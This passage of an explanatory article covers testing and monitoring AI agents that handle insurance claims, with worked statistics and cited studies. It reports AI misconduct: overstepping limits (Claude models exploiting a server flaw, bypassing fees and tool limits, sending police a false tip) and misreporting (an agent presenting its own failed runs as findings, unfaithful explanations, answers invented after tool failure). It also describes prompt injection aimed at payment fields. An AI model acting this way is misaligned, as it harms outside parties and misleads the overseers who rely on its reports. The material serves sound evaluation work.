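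Agreement rates can mislead when bad decisions are rare. A grader that passes every decision would agree with the insurer's experts 94% of the time. The grader in the table would agree with them only 89% of the time, although it catches four out of five bad decisions. The insurer should therefore measure separately how many bad decisions a grader catches and how many good ones it flags.

### Good decisions that end badly

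Another way to judge a decision is by its outcome, but this can be misleading. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of a system that decides which insurance claims need a specialist. A claim may look routine on all the available evidence and still turn into an expensive lawsuit, while a badly handled claim may settle quietly by luck. If the insurer labels past decisions by how the claims ended, it will count the first as an error and the second as a success.

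Suppose an inspection costs $600 and would uncover any fraud in the Ortega claim. With $26,000 at stake, inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above 600 / 26,000, or 2.3%. If the evidence puts the chance at 1%, the agent should pay the claim, because an inspection would save only $260 on average. That decision is sound even if Ortega later turns out to be a fraudster and the insurer has lost $26,000.

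Helzner suggests checking separately whether the system combines probabilities and stakes as a stated standard requires. One such standard is expected utility, which weights the value of each possible result by its probability. The insurer can test this without knowing how any claim ended. It makes copies of the file that differ only in the chance of fraud, set at 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The agent should pay in the first two and inspect in the others. An agent that inspects at 1% and pays at 5% is not weighing the risk sensibly, however its claims turn out.

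An agent can pass this test and still lose money because its fraud estimates are poorly calibrated. Checking calibration requires many outcomes, which Helzner warns can take months or years to arrive.

### What the reviewer should see

To judge a decision fairly, a reviewer needs the full context the agent had when it made the decision. The agent's summary is not enough, because it may leave out the letter on page 40. The reviewer should not see later events, since a handler who knows that Ortega was a fraudster will see warning signs in ordinary details.

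The reviewer also needs a record of what the agent did, not just its report. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the final report could easily have believed it. In another Epoch test, agents searched for a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Owen and Bye (2026) warn in the subtitle of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI "will claim otherwise", but this test measured the improvement directly, so nobody had to rely on the agents' claims.

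The reviewer should read the agent's explanation only after reaching a decision independently. A fluent explanation can persuade a reader even when it doesn't give the real reason for the decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In repeated runs, the remark about a divorce made the claims agent's decisions much less reliable. The agent might similarly refuse Ortega because of that remark and then write that the invoice lacked detail.

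If the policy and the documents require the payment, the Ortega decision is correct whatever caused the agent to make it, so the accuracy of the agent's explanation matters less to a reviewer who is checking only that decision. It matters a great deal if the insurer wants to use the explanation to predict what the agent will do next. Staff can test a stated reason by changing the facts it depends on. If the agent says it refused a claim because the invoice lacked detail, they can give it a copy of the file with a detailed invoice. If it still refuses, the missing detail was not the whole reason.

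## Testing agents that take many steps in changing conditions

A reviewer judges the Ortega payment by the evidence the agent had when it paid, but the agent gathered much of that evidence itself. Over perhaps 20 steps, it opened the file, looked up the policy, wrote to the plumber and read the reply, and each result affected what it did next. If it entered the wrong policy number at step 3, every later step could be a sensible response to the wrong policy.

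The steps of a task are not exchangeable, even when the tasks are. Step 15 could not have come before step 3, because its context contains the result of step 3. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey based on 120 papers, that this violates conformal prediction's assumption of exchangeability when testers apply the method to single steps.

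The remedy is to treat each trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions on one task, as a single case. If the insurer picks claims at random and the agent carries no memory from one claim to the next, the trajectories are exchangeable, and the earlier methods for samples, groups and thresholds apply to them. This leaves far fewer data points. If the agent takes 20 steps on each of 2,000 claims, the insurer has 2,000 cases, not 40,000.

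The insurer also has to define a failed trajectory. An agent might pay Ortega the right amount after sending the file to a stranger, so the definition should cover forbidden actions along the way as well as the final decision.

### How errors add up over 50 steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 50 steps. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance of a task without errors is

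0.99^50 ≈ 61%

To reach 98% under the same assumptions, the agent could make an error on only one step in about 2,500.

Both assumptions matter. An agent that searches under the wrong policy number may notice that the name doesn't match and search again. If it corrects four out of five errors this way, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the success rate rises to 90%.

Errors can also share a cause. If an unreadable scan spoils every step on 1% of files and the agent makes no other errors, its step accuracy and task success rate are both 99%. At the other extreme, each error could fall on a different task.

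| Errors, with 99% of steps right | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent, never repaired | 61% |
| Independent, four in five repaired | 90% |
| All on the same 1% of tasks, never repaired | 99% |
| Never more than one per task, never repaired | 50% |

Step accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent completes whole tasks. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step task that depends on one coin toss. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated on the steps in both versions. Multiplying those forecasts gives the whole task a 25% chance, which is wrong in both.

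Multiplication does work with the right probabilities. Let λ_t be the chance that step t fails when all earlier steps have succeeded. If no error is ever repaired, the success rate over T steps is exactly

(1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_T)

But only tasks still error-free at step t provide data for estimating λ_t. With 2,000 tasks and a 1% failure rate at every step, about 1,200 are still error-free after 50 steps and only about 270 after 200.

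Lin and colleagues measured how strongly errors depend on each other in real runs. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands, a step was more likely to succeed if all earlier steps had. Multiplying the step accuracies therefore underestimated the success rate for both models tested. In chains of separate questions, they found only weak evidence of such a link, in one of four set-ups. The insurer should count successful trajectories directly, which requires no assumption about how errors are related.

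Testers also need to check an agent's confidence at several points during a run. Suppose the agent understates its chance of success by 10 points at step 5 and overstates it by 10 points at step 40, just before it makes a payment. These errors cancel out when averaged, so the agent seems well calibrated even though it is overconfident when it is about to pay. Lin and colleagues found this late overconfidence in real runs. The agents' stated confidence also failed to consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number.

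As with referring whole claims, a person should step in only when the expected loss exceeds the cost of a review, so even a good forecast of failure is not enough to decide. Lin and colleagues note that two runs with the same risk of failure can differ greatly in how easy it is to undo a mistake. With a 5% chance of error, a $40 review is not worthwhile before the agent opens a document, but it is before the agent sends Ortega $26,000 that the insurer cannot get back. The insurer should place its reviews just before steps that nobody can undo.

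### Breaking a strategy that used to work

Agents rely on conditions that aren't stated in their instructions. For example, an agent that processes claims may always read the date of damage from the same database column, and nobody will notice this dependence until an engineer renames the column.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested what happens when such a condition changes. Their agents worked in a terminal, where they typed commands to a computer. The researchers created each test as follows:

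1. The model GPT-5.5 attempts a task several times. An analysis of its successful runs lists what they relied on, for example that a certain folder accepts new files.
2. GPT-5.5 then changes the environment so that one of these conditions no longer holds, for instance by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the grading script stay the same.
3. The software confirms that the original solution now fails and that an adapted one succeeds.
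4. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task without being told what is different. The researchers keep the task only if at least one attempt succeeds and the successful ones really adapt.

Seven models then attempted both versions of each task five times. These are the success rates on the largest of three test sets, with 140 pairs of tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
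| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

The average fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. On the two other test sets, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. GPT-5.4-mini ranked second on the original tasks but fourth on the changed ones, so an insurer that picked a model by its score in a stable environment could choose one that adapts badly.

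The models had more trouble adapting to the change than noticing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized it in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed. When the instructions described the change, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. An insurer that renames a database column should therefore include the change in its agent's instructions.

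The size of the drop does not predict how often agents will fail in real use, because the researchers chose changes that would break GPT-5.5's solutions. They also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once in both versions, which probably makes that model look better than it is. Each task had a single change, while a real software update can bring several at once. The insurer can still easily copy the method by taking files its agent handles well, changing one thing the agent relies on in a duplicate of its systems, and checking whether the agent adapts, refers the claim or mishandles it.

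### Why training can make agents brittle

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's training affects its response to change. They trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to use tools for simple map searches and calculations. One version learned by imitating 6,050 examples. Another learned by reinforcement: it tried tasks itself and received a reward for correct answers. Both did almost perfectly when conditions matched their training.

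The researchers then changed the wording of requests, the tools, the feedback from the tools, or the whole subject, for example from address searches to medical registration. The version trained by imitation tended to follow familiar names and routines. It kept calling a tool whose new description prohibited its use, and when a tool returned an instruction to use a different tool, it often continued as if the call had succeeded. The version trained by reinforcement performed better under most changes, but both did badly when the tools had to run in reverse order.

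Lv and colleagues also trained the imitation version on examples with disturbances added. The last two columns show how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, compared with unchanged conditions:

| Change | Ordinary examples | Examples with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description forbids its use | 50.4 | 4.1 |
| A tool's reply says to use another tool | 45.3 | 5.3 |
| The tools must run in the reverse order | 28.0 | 9.8 |

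The most worrying result came from tasks that had become impossible because a necessary tool had failed. The model declined only 0.2% of these tasks after ordinary imitation training, compared with 99.6% after training with disturbances. The version trained by reinforcement usually identified the tool failure but still made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suspect that it had learned to always answer because every training problem had a solution.

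Larger models on realistic tasks may respond quite differently, so these figures are mainly a reason to run similar tests. The disturbances in training were also of the same broad kinds as those in the tests, so the improvement shows only that agents can learn to handle problems their developers foresee. The insurer should at least switch off the policy database in a test and confirm that the agent refers the claim instead of inventing the policy's terms.

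### Situations nobody planned

On the open internet, agents also meet situations that no tester wrote down. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
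- using link-shortening services to get past limits in Claude's own tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

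A grader who looks only at final answers would miss most of this behavior, because an agent that gets around a fee and then answers correctly still passes. The workaround appears only in the trajectory, which is another reason to keep the full record and to define forbidden actions before the test.

The cases also show that testing on live systems can do harm. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, because a simulated website has only the forms and flaws that somebody thought to include. The insurer can test its agent on copies of its own systems with a fake inbox, but it will still have to watch for unexpected behavior after release.

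*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges at OpenAI search past conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then assess whether the assistant caused it. Such conversations are about twice as likely as others to include violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous words, ran it and lost entire rows of data. The assistant had guessed wrong about what the user meant, and this became visible only when the user complained.

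The insurer could search for annoyed replies from claimants in the same way. But a claimant who receives $20,000 too much is unlikely to complain, so this search can only supplement random checks.

### Separate limits for dangerous fields

A guarantee for an agent may cover less than it seems to. Suppose an agent is paying a plumber's invoice that arrived by email, and an attacker has hidden instructions in the email to use a different bank account. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads. The payment command has fields such as the account, the amount and a message. The agent can properly use the email to write the message, but it should not use the email to choose the account.

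Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, show that a single error limit for all fields is dangerous because, as with small groups of claims, all the errors may fall in one rare role. If one field in ten is an account number, a 1% limit on all fields lets attackers control up to 10% of the account numbers. In one of the paper's tests, a method with an overall limit of 10% kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked account, recipient or other target.

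Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each role, much as the insurer set separate margins for groups of claims. A program scores each field by how much more it resembles the untrusted material than the user's own request. For each role, they take the loosest threshold at which

(violations let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of calibration fields with that role. A 1% limit requires at least 99 such fields. They had 145 to 531 target fields for each model but at most 22 passwords and other credentials, so they put credentials in a pool with targets and commands. The 1% guarantee then covers the pool and not credentials separately.

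With a 2% limit, violations in target fields stayed at or below 0.3% for all six models tested. But the defense reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected suspicious calls, and to 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. The system also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. These are estimates from recorded runs, so they don't show what an agent would do after a rejection.

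The guarantee covers the values in the fields but not the choice of tool, the order of the calls, or actions the agent leaves out. An agent that pays the right account twice would pass. The violation rate also counts fields that nobody attacked, so it looks lower when attacks are rare. Calibrating on attacked fields alone avoids this. For account numbers, the insurer could more simply allow payments only to accounts it has already verified.

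A guarantee can also fail when other agents' messages enter the context. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions so that their prediction sets contained the right answer 90% of the time. They then added a made-up conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. With the same questions, the sets contained the right answer only 74% of the time.

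A small drop in average coverage could hide a large drop on some questions. In another test, which combined the four models' forecasts, an attacker applied this pressure only to the 10% of questions where the system seemed least certain. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. If the claims agent will read notes from a fraud-detection agent, the insurer should include such notes, some of them wrong, when it calibrates.

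### Thresholds that move after each error

Conditions also change while a system is in use. A threshold set in January may be too loose by June, when plumbers charge more. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts the threshold after every outcome. Suppose the insurer wants its ranges for repair bills to miss 10% of the time. It starts with an error setting of 10% and updates it after each bill:

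new setting = old setting + γ × (10% − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the bill fell outside the last range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the setting from 10% to 5.5%, so the next range is wider. Each hit raises the setting by half a percentage point, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Adding up all the updates over T claims gives

share of misses = 10% + (first setting − last setting) / (γ × T)

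The setting cannot drift far, because once it reaches zero the method returns an infinite range, which cannot miss, and once it reaches 100% the method returns an empty range, which always misses. With these numbers, the share of misses after 1,000 claims must be within 2 percentage points of 10%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that this kind of result holds for any sequence of data, even without exchangeability.

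But the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, and even a method that ignores the claims can meet it. The average also doesn't show which customers' claims are missed. With a step size of 0.005, the ranges could miss 23 storm claims in a row before the setting fell below zero. Later hits on ordinary claims would bring the average back to 10% without helping the customers affected by the storm. A larger step size reacts faster, but at 0.05, three misses in a row are enough to make the next range infinite.

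Stronger results exist for short periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that an earlier bound of this kind required three unrealistic assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known and that nobody refits the model. The paper's newer method requires none of them.

A system can also use moving thresholds to decide which cases to decline. Kotte compared them with the fixed thresholds of conformal risk control in 16 transfers, setting the threshold on one dataset and using it on another. The goal was an error rate of at most 10% among accepted cases. Fixed thresholds missed this target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and moving thresholds also missed it in 14 at each of the seven step sizes tested. The few runs that met the target declined almost every case.

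The new datasets were very hard, with error rates of 40% to 84% when no cases were declined. The formula for the smallest share of cases a system must decline gives 33% to 82% for these datasets, even with a perfect score for choosing which cases to decline. The adaptive method also controls a different average, which counts each declined case as error-free. If an agent declines 80% of claims and gets half of the rest wrong, its error rate is 10% by this count but 50% among the claims it decides.

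Adaptation worked much better when the data changed gradually. Fixed thresholds then missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations and adaptive ones in only one. (As printed, Kotte's update rule accepts more cases after an error instead of fewer. This is probably a misprint, since such a rule would hardly have helped.)

### A monitor that can be read at any time

The insurer also needs to know when to stop the agent. It could test every week whether the error rate has risen above 2%, but if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. A better monitor uses the same idea as the gambler's bets that told testers when to stop, except that this gambler bets that the agent is too error-prone:

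1. Start with a value of 1.
2. Have staff check claims picked at random from those the agent decided. After each one, multiply the value by 1 + 2 × (error − 0.02), where error is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.
3. Raise the alarm if the value ever reaches 20.

A wrong decision multiplies the value by 2.96 and a right one by 0.96. Three errors among the first nine claims are enough for an alarm. If the true error rate is 6% and the errors come at regular intervals, the value develops like this:

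| Claims checked | Errors | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 6 | 14.5 |
| 117 | 7 | 22.3, so raise the alarm |

On average, the logarithm of the value grows by

0.06 × ln 2.96 + 0.94 × ln 0.96 ≈ 0.027

per claim. The alarm requires a logarithm of ln 20, or about 3, so it takes on the order of 110 checked claims.

The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs and however often anyone looks at it. If the agent's error rate is 2% or lower, each claim multiplies the value by 1 or less on average, so the expected value never rises above 1. Suppose the insurer stops at the first alarm, when the value is at least 20. If alarms occurred more than 5% of the time, the expected value would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

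The bound requires that the next checked claim has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, whatever the earlier results were. A random sample from an agent that meets the target satisfies this. If staff choose suspicious files instead, they will find more errors and may cause a false alarm.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence. The factor of 2 in the formula is close to the best choice for detecting an error rate of 6%, but at a rate of 3% the value tends to shrink and the alarm may never go off. A factor of 0.5 would detect a rate of 3% after about 1,350 claims, though it would need about 210 to detect 6%. The insurer can run both monitors and use the average of their values, which also starts at 1 and keeps the same bound.

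A long period with few errors also makes the monitor slower to detect a later rise. After 1,000 claims with an error rate of 1%, the monitor's value is so close to zero that it would take about 1,200 more claims to detect a jump to 6%. The insurer can fix this by restarting the monitor every month. To keep the chance of a false alarm over a whole year at 5%, it would raise the alarm level from 20 to 240, and detecting a 6% error rate would then take about 205 claims.

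### Late and missing outcomes

The monitor can use a claim only once someone knows whether the decision was right. Staff can often tell from the file, but sometimes they must wait for an appeal or a final bill. Suppose the agent decides 65,000 claims a year, staff check ten a day, and each result takes 30 days. If the error rate jumps to 6%, the alarm comes after about 41 days. By then the agent will have decided about 7,300 more claims, about 440 of them wrongly.

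Delays can also break the 5% bound. Customers may complain about a wrong refusal within a week, while it takes a month to confirm that a decision was right. If staff enter results as they arrive, the early results will include too many wrong decisions. Staff should instead enter results in the order they picked the claims.

Some outcomes never arrive, for instance because a claimant gives up. Counting these decisions as right preserves the bound, since it can only lower the value, but it can also hide a real problem. If the agent gets 6% of claims wrong and half of those errors never come to light, the measured error rate is 3% and the monitor will probably not raise an alarm.

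Detectors that do not need outcomes can give an earlier warning. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested one that compares a model's last 50 decisions with its usual mix of decisions. For the claims agent, it might detect a rise in refusals from 10% to 30%. It detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each right answer was, which detectors based on confidence or input text missed. The researchers set it to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of streams without a shift. But such a detector cannot detect that a court ruling has made the agent's usual refusals wrong, because the files and decisions look the same as before.

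After an alarm, the insurer has to find out when it can use the agent again. Kotte proves that when outcomes are known only for accepted cases and conditions can change in any way, no method that accepts any cases can guarantee the target. A monitor that also received outcomes for declined cases stayed within the target on all 16 transfers, and it still accepted 65% to 97% of cases where the target was achievable. The insurer can collect such outcomes by having the agent make trial decisions on claims that staff are already handling. It can then compare the agent's decisions with those of staff before letting the agent pay any claims.
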